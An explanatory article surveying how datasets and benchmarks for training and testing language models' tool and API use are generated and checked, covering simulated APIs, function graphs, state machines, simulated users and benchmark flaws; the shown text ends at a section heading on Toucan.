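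The substitute server made scores stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the tools that still worked, ChatGPT's score with the search fell only from 68.1 to 67.3 percent. They also asked three people to compare real and simulated responses from 70 APIs. The reviewers often couldn't tell which was which, and when they did choose, they tended to pick the simulated response as more realistic.

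That result shows that the responses were believable, not that they matched the real service's behavior. They differ partly because the instructions told GPT-4 to leave the error field empty and to write useful content even if the stored examples were mostly error messages. A holiday service that accepts only "JP" would reject a request for "Japan", but this simulator would probably return the holidays anyway, so a model could pass the test without learning to get the argument right.

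### A model trained to imitate real APIs

Guo and colleagues tried to fix this with MirrorAPI, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on real requests and responses. They downloaded current documentation from RapidAPI and had a language model generate realistic situations in which someone would use each API, then write requests to fit them. This produced more varied requests than asking for them directly. They made 200 calls to each available API and tried each failed call up to three times.

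Guo and colleagues removed most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 caused by missing or incorrect parameters, so that MirrorAPI would learn to reject bad requests. GPT-4o removed responses that contradicted the documentation, then wrote additional request-response pairs modelled on the real ones. The training set has 95,272 pairs from 7,437 APIs, and Guo and colleagues don't say how many of the pairs GPT-4o wrote. For 44,440 pairs, they had OpenAI's o1-preview explain how the API might have arrived at its response, and trained MirrorAPI to produce these explanations as well.

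The main test of fidelity used the similarity score from the earlier comparison of GPT-4o's responses with real ones:

| Calls in the test | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs in the training data | 52.8 to 55.8 | 88.7 to 94.2 |
| Successful calls to new APIs | 63.1 | 69.9 |
| Failed calls to new APIs | 36.0 | 94.1 |

MirrorAPI is very good at imitating APIs it has seen. On successful calls to APIs it hasn't seen, it scores only 6.8 points higher than GPT-4o, so most of its accuracy comes from knowing particular services, and we can't assume it will be as accurate on others. Its score for failed calls is impressive, but those 100 calls came from just 22 APIs, and error messages about parameters probably vary less than successful responses.

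On the 158 tasks where GPT-4o's simulated services had lowered models' scores, the scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services. This is good evidence that MirrorAPI can stand in for the APIs it was trained on. It is weaker evidence for unfamiliar services, because the researchers drew the tasks from the APIs available to them, and nearly all the APIs they had collected were in the training data.

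MirrorAPI did much worse on calls stored in StableToolBench. Its responses to a sample of these calls scored 27.1 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The score rose to 84.9 only after further training on 110,700 stored calls.

The filtering also limits what models can learn from MirrorAPI. Guo and colleagues removed responses that contradicted a service's documentation and those where the connection failed mid-task, though real services sometimes produce both. They acknowledge that models need to cope with connection failures, and suggest adding simulated failures. They also suggest using MirrorAPI to train tool-using models, but did not test this.

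### Turning databases into APIs

Elder and colleagues built *Live API-Bench* from BIRD-SQL, a collection of databases with questions written by people. Each question comes with a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. They turned these queries into API calls that anyone can run on their own computer, which avoided both live services and simulation by language models. They kept a question only if the calls returned exactly the same result as the original query.

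They used 11 databases, which average seven tables and 358,000 rows, and built three sets of tools:

| Version | Tools | Average calls per question | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | General functions for filtering, sorting and retrieving data |
| SEL | 1,256 | 2.9 | More specific functions, including one for each column of data |
| REST | 1,250 | 1 | An endpoint that answers the whole question |

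For a question about magnet schools (US public schools with specialized programs), the SLOT version needs two calls to `filter_data` and one to `retrieve_data`. The first call selects the magnet schools, the second narrows them down by a number, and the third gets the requested column. The second and third calls each use the previous call's output, a dependence between steps that many ToolBench tasks lack.

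The tasks were hard for the models of 2024. When it could see each response before making the next call, the best model completed 15 percent of the SLOT tasks, 17 percent of the SEL tasks and 50 percent of the REST tasks. Elder and colleagues then replaced the function and argument names with meaningless ones. Scores fell slightly on REST, where each endpoint has a detailed description, and to almost zero on SLOT and SEL, where the descriptions are general and the models had relied heavily on names.

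This approach suits training because every response is correct and every answer can be checked reliably. A model can repeat a task thousands of times without quotas or fees, and the data stay the same. MirrorAPI can't guarantee a correct response, however closely it imitates a service's style.

The tools are less realistic. A language model wrote the REST endpoints to fit existing questions, whereas a real company designs an API before it knows what users will ask. The bias towards lookups also remains, because BIRD-SQL's queries only read data, so none of the tasks adds, changes or deletes a record. Elder and colleagues explain that allowing such changes would require a separate, controlled copy of the database, so that one attempt could not affect the next.

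The best compromise depends on what the model needs to learn. Simulated responses suit practice in choosing a function and reading its output, but for learning a service's unwritten rules, a few real calls, including failed ones, may be more useful than many plausible simulated ones. Practice in changing data requires software that keeps track of what the model did and can be reset afterwards. Stored responses and read-only databases can't do this, and few public APIs allow it.

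## Why do so many datasets stop at one call or one request?

Even researchers with thousands of working tools mostly built short tasks. *MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier datasets for training or testing tool use. Six of them, including APIBench and Qin and colleagues' ToolBench, have only one user message per task. The other two are API-Bank and ToolAlpaca, although ToolAlpaca's simulated users only supply missing details and never make a second request.

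Some datasets, such as APIBench, stop after one call, while others, such as ToolBench, allow several steps but stop after the first answer. Both limits make data cheaper to generate and easier to check. Until late 2024, the most widely used test also gave researchers little reason to go beyond these limits.

### What the generator can write

A language model that sees one tool's documentation will write requests for that tool, as happened with ToolAlpaca. Showing it more tools helps only if someone might want to use them together. APIGen, the 2024 dataset built mostly from ToolBench's surviving services, has 3,673 APIs. Covering them one at a time takes one prompt each, but there are about 6.7 million possible pairs and 8.3 billion groups of three. Most of these make as little sense as ToolBench's combination of cricket news and chemical elements, so researchers need a way to find the sensible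 ones.

Calls that depend on earlier results are also harder to generate. The simplest way to make a record is to have a model write the request and the calls together, before running anything. This doesn't work for tasks like adding Marine Day to a calendar, because someone has to run or simulate the first call before the model can write the next one.

Adding a second turn takes still more work. What a user says next depends on the answer to the first request, so dataset builders have to simulate the user. They usually do this with another language model, which can make its own mistakes.

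### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on each step gets five steps in a row right about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
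| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

This means that long records take many more calls to produce. A model that gets each call right 90 percent of the time needs about 66,700 attempts to produce 60,000 correct one-step records. For 60,000 correct five-step records, it needs about 101,600 attempts, or 508,000 calls if every attempt runs to the end. That is over seven times as many calls, but each long record contains five correct calls, so the model makes only about 1.7 calls for each correct one in the dataset, compared with 1.1 for short records. A researcher who measures a dataset by its number of records will therefore overestimate the advantage of short tasks.

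Real steps aren't independent. A model that reads an error message may fix its call, and some tasks are easy at every step, so the true figure can be higher than 59 percent. It can also be lower if the model loses track of the conversation as it grows.

An early mistake may spoil later turns, and Wang and colleagues built this into one of their scores. A correct turn that comes k turns after the most recent mistake earns 1 − e⁻ᵏ points, which is 0.63 for the next turn and 0.86 for the one after that. In a four-turn conversation with one mistake, the average score is 0.75 if the mistake comes last and 0.61 if it comes first. They based the formula on their intuition about how much harm an early mistake does, not on measurements.

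### Many correct paths

A program can check a single call against a reference, as in the Gorilla experiments, but a longer task usually has more than one correct solution, and a program that accepts only the recorded one would reject the others. Three independent calls can be made in six orders, and five can be made in 120. To find Marine Day, a model could list all of Japan's holidays or search for one by name, and it might reasonably check the calendar before adding anything to it.

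τ-bench instead checks the final state, but this requires software that can be reset, which few public APIs allow. The other common option is to use a language model as a judge, which proved unreliable for ToolBench.

### APIGen's three checks

Liu, Hoang and colleagues took advantage of how easy short records are to check. To the 3,539 web APIs they had kept from ToolBench, they added 134 Python functions. A language model received the documentation for one or more of these, along with some example records, and wrote new requests with the matching calls. Each record then had to pass three checks:

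1. **Format.** A program reads the calls and rejects any with functions or arguments that aren't in the documentation.
2. **Execution.** The program runs the calls and rejects records that produce errors.
3. **Meaning.** Another language model reads the request, the calls and the results, and judges whether they fit together.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris, but the record has a call only for Palo Alto. The call is well formed and runs without an error, so only the third check can catch the problem.

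The researchers tried four open models as generators and aimed for 40,000 records from each:

| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 (38%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

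The row for Mixtral-8x7B adds up to only 39,000, which the paper doesn't explain. The public dataset of about 60,000 records comes from the two strongest generators. The checks rejected 19,957 of these generators' 80,000 attempts, and 45 percent of those rejections came from the check on meaning, for records that would have passed if execution had been the only test.

When the researchers put rejected records back into the training data, their models' test scores fell, and the smaller model's fell more, so the checks were worth having. But they would have rejected far more data if the tasks had been longer. If five steps each had to pass independently at DeepSeek-V2's rate of 84 percent, only 42 percent of records would survive. At DeepSeek-Coder's rate, about half a percent would.

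APIGen's requests come in four types:

| Type | Functions offered | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One |
| Multiple | Several | One, to the most suitable function |
| Parallel | One | Several, issued together |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Several, issued together |

"Multiple" refers to the number of functions on offer, not the number of steps. None of the four types requires the model to read one response before making the next call. APIGen also added accepted records to the generator's pool of examples, which would have made similar records more likely. Liu, Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that APIGen covers only single-turn requests and say they plan to extend it.

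### ToolACE's large tool set and few conversations

*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticized earlier datasets for relying on public APIs and single-turn requests. The team had a language model read technical manuals, API documentation and similar texts, and list the subjects and functions it found. From these lists, a model wrote definitions of new APIs, then varied them by adding parameters or constraints. With some real APIs included, the collection reached 26,507 APIs in 390 subject areas. The paper's comparison with earlier work overstates the number of APIs in ToolAlpaca, because the 3,938 it lists is ToolAlpaca's number of records.

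Three language models then played the user, the assistant and the tool. Unlike in ToolAlpaca, the user could make further requests until the conversation reached a set length, and some tasks had dependent calls. The method could therefore produce long conversations, but the published data contain few. In a comparison by Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, only 509 of ToolACE's 11,300 records (4.5 percent) have more than one turn.

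The published records are only part of the full dataset, so the share of conversations in the full set could be different. For one experiment, the researchers selected the easiest, middle and hardest records, 60,000 of each, so the full set probably has at least 180,000.

ToolACE's difficulty control may have kept some tasks short. ToolACE measured a record's difficulty as the fine-tuning loss of the model it planned to train, averaged over the tokens in the recorded response. Loss generally rose with the number of APIs a task used, and if a record was too hard, the model playing the user had to write a simpler request. Some evidence supported this rule, since an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better after training on the middle 60,000 records than on the easiest or hardest.

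ToolACE's records were also harder to verify than APIGen's, because most of its APIs had no working implementation. A program compared the calls with the documentation, and language models checked for made-up arguments, incomplete answers and tool responses that didn't fit the API's definition.

Even the newer Toucan dataset, which runs its calls on real MCP servers, started with single-turn tasks. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues got multi-turn conversations only by adding a separate stage to their main process.

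### What the tests rewarded

Patil, Mao and colleagues released the first version of BFCL in February 2024, with 2,000 single-turn test cases. APIGen's four types of request are based on BFCL's categories. xLAM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on APIGen, scored 85.65 percent on BFCL and ranked sixth, above several versions of GPT-4. The model it was fine-tuned from scored 40.41 percent.

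BFCL's second version, in August 2024, added functions and requests contributed by companies and other users, but each test case still had one turn. Conversations arrived with the third version that September. Liu, Huang and colleagues reported these early results, in percent:

| Model | Single-turn, original | Single-turn, contributed | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.65 | 73.39 | 21.62 |
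| GPT-4o mini | 82.83 | 67.53 | 25.75 |
| ToolACE-8B | 89.27 | 73.21 | 14.37 |
| xLAM-7b-fc-r | 86.83 | 68.81 | 0.00 |

ToolACE-8B ranked third overall despite solving only one in seven multi-turn tasks. The last model in the table, from the xLAM series, for which the researchers cite APIGen, scored zero, which suggests that it couldn't work with the conversation format at all. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did poorly too, so a lack of conversations in the public datasets can't be the whole explanation.

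The choice of test also affected how researchers judged their data. When Liu, Huang and colleagues tested how their checks, the difficulty of the records and the variety of APIs affected the model, they used only the original single-turn part of BFCL because it had more test cases. More varied APIs improved the results, but these tests would not have shown whether a change made the model better at conversations.

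BFCL has since moved much further from single calls. Its fourth version was released in July 2025 and was still current in late October 2026. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, web search and memory tasks make up 40 percent of its overall score and multi-turn tasks 30 percent. The two groups of single-turn calls count for 10 percent each, as does recognising when no function fits. This version also tests how sensitive models are to changes in format. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a joint project with the Berkeley team, converts existing test cases into speech.

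*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examines a flaw in the multi-turn part. Each test case has one reference solution and a series of user messages fixed in advance. Two of the four categories include a turn where the model lacks something it needs, so it should ask or explain the problem instead of acting. The scoring program skips that turn and grades the others. A clarifying question can't get a proper answer either, because the text version ends the turn as soon as the model writes an ordinary message, then sends the next fixed message.

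GPT-5.4 scored 34.0 percent on the 800 multi-turn cases, below open models with 27 and 9 billion parameters. That ranking is probably not a good measure of general ability. If developers choose training data by this score, they have little reason to include examples of a model asking for missing information.

### What happens after the first answer

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested both clarifying questions and follow-up requests. They took 1,827 tools with 11,004 endpoints from ToolBench and had a language model write 2,620 requests that lacked important details. In one, the user says there's "a big game coming up soon" and asks when it is. The missing details are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The model being tested has to find out what the user means, then choose from 48 endpoints.

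Another language model plays the user. It reveals the details when asked, then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. The tools' responses come from StableToolBench, so they are stored or simulated, and a language model judges whether each request succeeded.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Complete dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
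| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 26.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the nine models tested. It resolved 69.6 percent of requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8 percent of dialogues. If success on each request were independent, it would complete all three in about 34 percent of dialogues (0.696³). The actual rate is higher, perhaps because some dialogues are easier throughout, or because a model that finds the right tool early can keep using it.

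All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the judge was given only the tool responses from the current request. If a model correctly reused information from an earlier request, the judge could wrongly mark it as made up. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this lowered the scores.

The results also don't show that training data caused the failures. The researchers didn't train models on different data and compare them, and the scores depend on the simulated users and tools as well as the models.

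Experience with the simulated user does show why such conversations are hard to generate. In a separate set of 1,272 user messages, an automatic check flagged 43 percent as faulty, for example because they repeated something or ignored the conversation so far. The same language model then rewrote nearly all of the flagged messages, and people preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs.

Judging the finished conversations was difficult too. A language model rated each one for qualities such as consistency, relevance and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini received the highest overall rating of the nine models, although it had the second-lowest success rate. It made few calls and wrote coherent answers, but often left the request unresolved. Selecting training data by ratings like these could keep many polished conversations in which the user never got what they asked for.

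## How are longer tasks and conversations generated?

In *ToolDial* (2025), Shim, Seo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when given no guidance, wrote repetitive dialogues that favored certain APIs. Usually the user just asked for something and the system answered. When a model writes a long conversation all at once, an early mistake can also spoil the rest, and later messages need tool responses that don't exist yet.

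Researchers therefore fix an outline before anyone writes the text. It can come from links between functions, from simpler tasks, from a plan that a program has already run, or from a model of what the application allows at each point.

### Following links between functions

Some functions return values that other functions need. Drawing an arrow between each such pair gives a graph, and a path through the graph is a series of calls that could belong to one task. Suppose a travel service has four functions:

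```text
searchFlights ── flight_id ──→ bookFlight ── booking_id ──→ bookTransfer
      │
      └── price ──→ convertCurrency
```

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magnet*, turned paths like these into conversations. Applied to the travel service, their method would go like this:

1. A program starts at `searchFlights` and follows a random arrow at each step. It might reach `bookFlight` and then `bookTransfer`, which gives three turns with one function each.
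2. An operation called Merge joins some neighboring turns. Here it puts `bookFlight` and `bookTransfer` together, so one request needs both.
3. Insert adds a function that the request implies but doesn't mention. If the user wants a price in euros and the search returns pounds, the model also needs `convertCurrency`.
4. Split adds an empty turn, in which the model should make no call because a detail or a function is missing.
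5. A language model writes the first request from the functions' documentation and fills in the arguments. The program runs the calls, and the language model uses the responses when it writes the next turn.

The finished conversation has four calls in three turns:

| Turn | The user's message | The model's calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the price in euros of the cheapest flight from London to Edinburgh on 12 May | `searchFlights`, then `convertCurrency` with the price of £80 |
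| 2 | Asks for a seat on it and a taxi to the Rose Hotel, but doesn't say who is travelling | None, because the model has to ask for the passenger's name |
| 3 | Gives the name, Maya Lind | `bookFlight` with the flight's identifier from turn 1, then `bookTransfer` with the new booking's identifier |

Magnet's graph covers 5,011 functions, and walks through it are seven steps long. After building each outline, Yin and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the assistant and gave it the correct calls as hints. Their 34,000 training records include 7,800 with several turns, which average 4.71 turns and 15.13 calls. Most of the others have a single turn.

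They measured what each operation added by training a 14-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and testing it on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Training data | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|
| None | 5.38% |
| Random walks only | 12.75% |
| With Merge | 20.63% |
| With Merge and Insert | 29.25% |
| With Merge, Insert and Split | 33.38% |
| All three, but without hints for Gemini | 18.88% |

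The hints mattered because Gemini scored only 20.75 percent on these tasks, and a model that simply copied it would have had little to learn from.

Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the test. Magnet's functions include those from BFCL's multi-turn tasks, although a language model rewrote their names and descriptions. ToolQuery, a test with 60 tasks, is better evidence because none of its functions appear in the training data. The model's success rate on ToolQuery rose from 51.7 percent before any of this training to 73.3 percent after further training on pairs of good and bad conversations, a gain of 13 tasks.

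### Links that work only on paper

Two functions can be incompatible even when they use the same type of value and the same name for it. ToolDial's graph of 4,474 RapidAPI services at first linked a basketball function to a baseball function because both use a `tournamentId`, but the baseball service can't use a basketball tournament's identifier. In the travel example, `bookFlight` would reject a `flight_id` that came from another airline's search.

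Shim and colleagues created their links by comparing the names and descriptions of inputs and outputs. They kept 4,857 of roughly 500 million possible links. An automatic check judged only 70.9 percent of those 4,857 valid, and they removed the rest before writing any dialogues.

They also checked 5,501 unlinked pairs and found that 5 percent should have been linked. They conclude that the graph contains most of the valid links, but 5 percent of 500 million pairs would be 25 million missing links. Unless the sample was unusual or the check too generous, the graph contains very few of the valid links.

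The check relied on a language model that simulates APIs, so it could approve a link that a real service would reject. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead tested links by calling the live services and dropped those that kept failing.

ToolDial's conversations use one API or a linked pair. In one conversation, the user wants a basketball league's home standings, which require a season and a tournament identifier. The user knows the season but not the tournament, so the system finds a second API that lists tournaments, asks the user to pick one, and uses its identifier for the original request. The second call is needed for a realistic reason, even though the user makes only one request.

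The dataset has 11,111 dialogues that average 8.95 turns. Shim and colleagues count each message as a turn, so the average dialogue has only four or five messages from the user. After training on the data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right next action 91.0 percent of the time, up from 35.5 percent. But the test dialogues came from the same 23 outlines as the training data, and the model got every step right in only 28.3 percent of them.

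### Combining simple tasks

*Facilitating Multi-turn Function Calling for LLMs via Compositional Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from tasks instead of functions. In its method, BUTTON, GPT-4o writes a simple task, such as finding today's flights from London to Edinburgh. GPT-4o then adds a task that can run alongside it, such as getting Edinburgh's hourly forecast, and a third that needs both answers. Together they become one request for the weather in Edinburgh when the first flight arrives.

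GPT-4o writes the functions only after the task exists, which avoids the strange combinations of tools in ToolBench. The drawback is that the functions are invented and cannot be run, so GPT-4o also simulates the tools, along with the user and the assistant. The simulated assistant sees how the request breaks down into simple tasks, but the finished training record does not include this breakdown.

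Chen and colleagues call the 8,000 resulting records "multi-turn", but they mostly mean several steps for a single request. After training on these records together with general instructions, Llama-3-8B solved 35.0 percent of ToolQuery's tasks, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version solved 5.0 percent. Replacing either half of the method with one simple prompt lowered the success rate by a relative average of 15 percent, so simpler generation would have given much of the benefit. The researchers filtered out combined tasks that didn't match their parts, but acknowledge that they didn't verify the data further.

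### Checking a plan before the conversation

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, put far more work into verification. They used the retail and airline software from τ-bench, which has 28 functions across the two companies, 13 of which change data. Each task starts as a plan with an instruction for the customer, the correct calls and the information the agent should provide. The plan goes through five stages:

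1. A program picks related functions from a graph, along with company rules, customer data and a persona. A language model uses these to write the plan.
2. The program checks the plan's format, runs the calls and records how they change the database.
3. Automated tests check that the calls follow the company's rules, including rules about how one call affects the next.
4. Several language models judge whether the changes fulfil the instruction, and the majority decides.
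5. If the plan fails, the language model revises it using the feedback, for up to three rounds in retail and five in airline.

With the feedback, 70 percent of plans eventually passed, compared with 28 percent without it. To create longer tasks, the researchers combined passing plans that shared a persona. They then repeated the checks on rules and meaning, because two valid plans can conflict, for example if one returns an order and the other cancels it.

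The conversation begins only after that. A language model plays the customer, who knows the instruction but not the functions and gradually reveals the details. GPT-4o plays the agent. The program keeps the conversation only if the final database and the agent's answers match the plan, as in τ-bench's scoring. The simulation succeeded for 67 percent of tasks, with up to three attempts each.

The public dataset has 5,000 conversations. On average, the conversations have six user messages and seven tool calls. Prabhakar and colleagues used their data to train a series of models named xLAM-2:

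| Model | τ-bench | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70B | 56.2% | 75.12% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 46.7% | 69.25% |
| GPT-4o, function-calling mode | 52.9% | 41.00% |

The 70-billion-parameter model also ranked first on BFCL overall in April 2025, scoring 78.19 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, without this training, scored 38.2 percent on τ-bench.

The training data uses the same functions and rules as τ-bench, so the τ-bench scores don't show whether the models can serve an unfamiliar company. The BFCL scores are more encouraging on this point. However, Prabhakar and colleagues also trained the models on APIGen's single-turn records and other agent data, so the new conversations may not explain the whole gain.

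A later test of xLAM-2-8B suggests that the benefit was partly specific to the two companies. *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 57.5 percent on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 40.0 percent on its airline tasks, but only 12.5 percent on its telecom tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, with no tool training beyond Meta's own, scored 22.5 percent on telecom.

### Keeping track of what the application allows

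A simple graph showing which function can follow another leaves out everything before the last call. *Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a finite-state machine, which lists the states an application can be in and what moves it from one to another. Each function has a guard, which sets the conditions under which the model may call it, and transitions, which describe how the call changes the application's state.

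One of their examples is a car whose `startEngine` function has a guard that requires locked doors and a pressed brake pedal. A program that walks through the state machine can't start the engine until it has called `lockDoors` and `pressBrakePedal`, in either order and possibly several turns earlier. A graph that considers only the previous call could allow `startEngine` right after `pressBrakePedal`, even with the doors unlocked.

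A language model needs only two prompts to build the machine from the documentation and a few sample conversations. The program then chooses a length between 2 and 10 turns and takes a random walk through it, adjusting the odds so that all functions appear about equally often. At some points it adds an instruction to look up or calculate a value before the next call. A language model then writes the whole conversation from this outline in one go.

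Fainman and colleagues trained two small models for each set of functions and measured how often they got an entire conversation right:

| Functions | No outline | Function graph | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 43.9% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| Travel | 47.8% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Vehicle | 18.8% | 19.7% | 22.5% |
| File system | 67.3% | 84.5% | 80.2% |
| Tickets and travel | 38.5% | 36.6% | 47.2% |

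They estimate that, compared with using no outline, the state machine improves scores by an average of 10.1 points and the function graph by 7.9. The standard errors are 2.6 and 3.2 points, so the gap between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The graph was also simpler than Magnet's, because it recorded only which functions had appeared together in the sample conversations.

Turnslide's advantage in efficiency is clearer. Fainman and colleagues re-implemented APIGen-MT and gave both methods 20 million tokens to generate trading conversations. APIGen-MT needed 107 calls to a language model for each conversation and produced 109 conversations, while Turnslide needed one call for each and produced 721. A model trained on Turnslide's data got 70.7 percent of conversations right, compared with 53.7 percent for one trained on APIGen-MT's. Turnslide's model had over six times as many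 training examples, so its higher score doesn't mean that each example was better. The comparison also covers only one set of functions.

Turnslide saves money partly by not running the calls. It checks only that the calls match the documentation and that the conversations aren't near-duplicates. Nobody verifies the state machine, so one wrong guard could put the same mistake in hundreds of conversations.

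### Writing tasks at the limit of the model's ability

All these datasets stay the same while the model improves. This is a problem for reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, because the comparison gives no training signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 1.

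RODS uses this to select which new tasks to write. It starts from 400 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and the model attempts each one 16 times. An attempt's score is the share of turns in which the calls ran properly and left the application in the right state. RODS can use tasks with an average score between 0.20 and 0.85 as patterns for new ones, giving priority to those closest to 0.5.

A language model then plans a task with a similar structure but different functions or details. For example, one original task converts liters to gallons, starts a car and checks whether it can reach a city. The new task makes the same conversion, but then adds fuel and checks a different route. A program runs the planned calls, and a language model rewrites all the user's messages together so that they form one coherent story. RODS later removes generated tasks that have become too easy or remain too hard.

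Fang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400 other BFCL tasks:

| Training | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.13% |
| 400 fixed tasks | 50.00% |
| The same, plus variants of randomly chosen tasks | 51.25% |
| The same, plus variants of tasks near the limit (RODS) | 56.00% |

Most of the improvement with RODS came from the original 400 tasks. Variants of random tasks added almost nothing, so the choice of which tasks to vary mattered. A similar-sized model trained on 17,000 ready-made conversations scored 56.5 percent, while RODS used about 800 tasks at a time. But generating tasks during training doubled the GPU-hours, and the method needs software that can run and check every call.

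Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Close the Loop*, also generated new conversations aimed at tasks that were hard for their model. They report that a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 19.8 to 70.9 percent on BFCL, but the lower figure is for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. The standard instruction-tuned version, which people would actually use, already scored 62.2 percent, so the improvement over it was 8.7 points.

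### Missing details, changed requests and errors

The easiest way to create an obstacle is to remove something from a complete task. In one RODS example, the user wants a new folder, but the program has removed `mkdir`, the function that creates folders. The model should explain that it can't create the folder. In the next turn, the function is available again, and the model should use it.

RODS removes details from a request by making it vague. In one example, a user looks up a stock and then asks for the average of "those two percentage changes we just saw". The correct response in the record is to ask the user for the numbers. But if the earlier tool response contained them, a good assistant would use them, and training on this record would teach the model to ask unnecessary questions.

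In Magnet, adding Split raised scores by 5.5 points on tasks with a missing function and 7.5 points on tasks with a missing detail. BFCL doesn't grade the turn where the model should ask for what is missing, so these gains may reflect better behavior in the turns around it. As Yin and colleagues added to their training data more single-turn requests that no available function could fulfil, their model got better at declining to call a function but worse at completing multi-turn tasks. They settled on making such requests about 15 to 17 percent of the data.

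*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of conversations, one that handles an incomplete or impossible request correctly and one that doesn't. Training a model to prefer the correct version raised its score for gathering information from 44 to 94.8 percent and its score for declining unsuitable tool calls from 9.6 to 91 percent.

Users who change their minds are harder to find. ToolDial's eight user actions include failing to supply a detail and rejecting a suggestion, but not revising an earlier request. Only one of its 23 outlines includes a rejection, and the system then gives up. APIGen-MT fixes the customer's goal before the conversation starts, so the customer can change a request only if the plan already includes the change. A state machine could help, because a path through its states can include a booking and then a cancellation.

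Training data usually gives models less practice with errors than their importance would suggest. Magnet uses its own model's wrong calls as the bad half of each training pair, but it removes conversations from its main training data if a turn ends with a message such as "Bad request". When a planned call fails in RODS, a language model may change the starting data, for instance by opening a closed stock market. This keeps the task usable but removes a situation that the trained model might face in real use. *ToolWeave* (2026) instead adds controlled noise to its conversations after generating them.

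### How realistic are simulated users?

A language model that plays a customer can forget its instructions, or the agent can persuade it to ask for something else. Prabhakar and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write four possible messages for each turn and choose the one that best fits the instructions. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's average success rate as the agent rose from 62.8 to 67.0 percent, and the variance across five runs fell from 11.1 to 2.6. The agent was the same, so the improvement apparently came from the customer's greater consistency. Real customers also lose track of what they wanted, and a model trained only with consistent simulated customers may be less prepared for them.

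Keeping only successful conversations probably adds to this bias. If the customer is confusing and the agent fails, the conversation is left out of the training data, even though the agent may have handled most of it well. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be useful and suggest training on them as examples of what to avoid.

Simulated users can also sound alike. To vary GPT-4o's wording, Shim and colleagues gave it a choice of phrases for certain actions, such as "Yes, please proceed" for accepting a suggestion. Three students rated 100 of the dialogues at 2.54 out of 3 for naturalness, but a set of polite, natural dialogues can still leave out people who are impatient or contradict themselves. APIGen-MT uses personas to give its simulated customers different backgrounds, but these don't necessarily make them less cooperative.

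Li and colleagues specify what each simulated user knows and doesn't know. The user therefore can't supply every detail on request, and the assistant has to work out the missing information over several turns. However, a language model still decides how the user reacts.

These problems are hard to detect with the usual tests because BFCL uses fixed messages and τ-bench uses simulated customers, so a model can score well on both without ever having interacted with a person.

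## Do newer collections of real tools close the gap?

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench from documentation that thousands of RapidAPI developers had each written in their own way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes such documentation much easier to collect. Every server answers the same `tools/list` request, so one program can read the documentation of thousands of servers.

*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gathered 78,302 candidate servers and 284,845 tool records by June 2026. The number of usable tools is lower, because some candidates aren't MCP servers and a tool can appear twice, once from a directory and once from the server itself. The researchers' program could query only servers that needed no credentials or local setup.

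MCP standardizes how a model reaches a service, but the service is often one that already had an API. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding that 92 percent of MCP tools are bare wrappers around existing APIs. A wrapped API can still require a login, charge for calls or shut down, and the wrapper may leave out some of the API's operations.

### Toucan: real responses on a large scale

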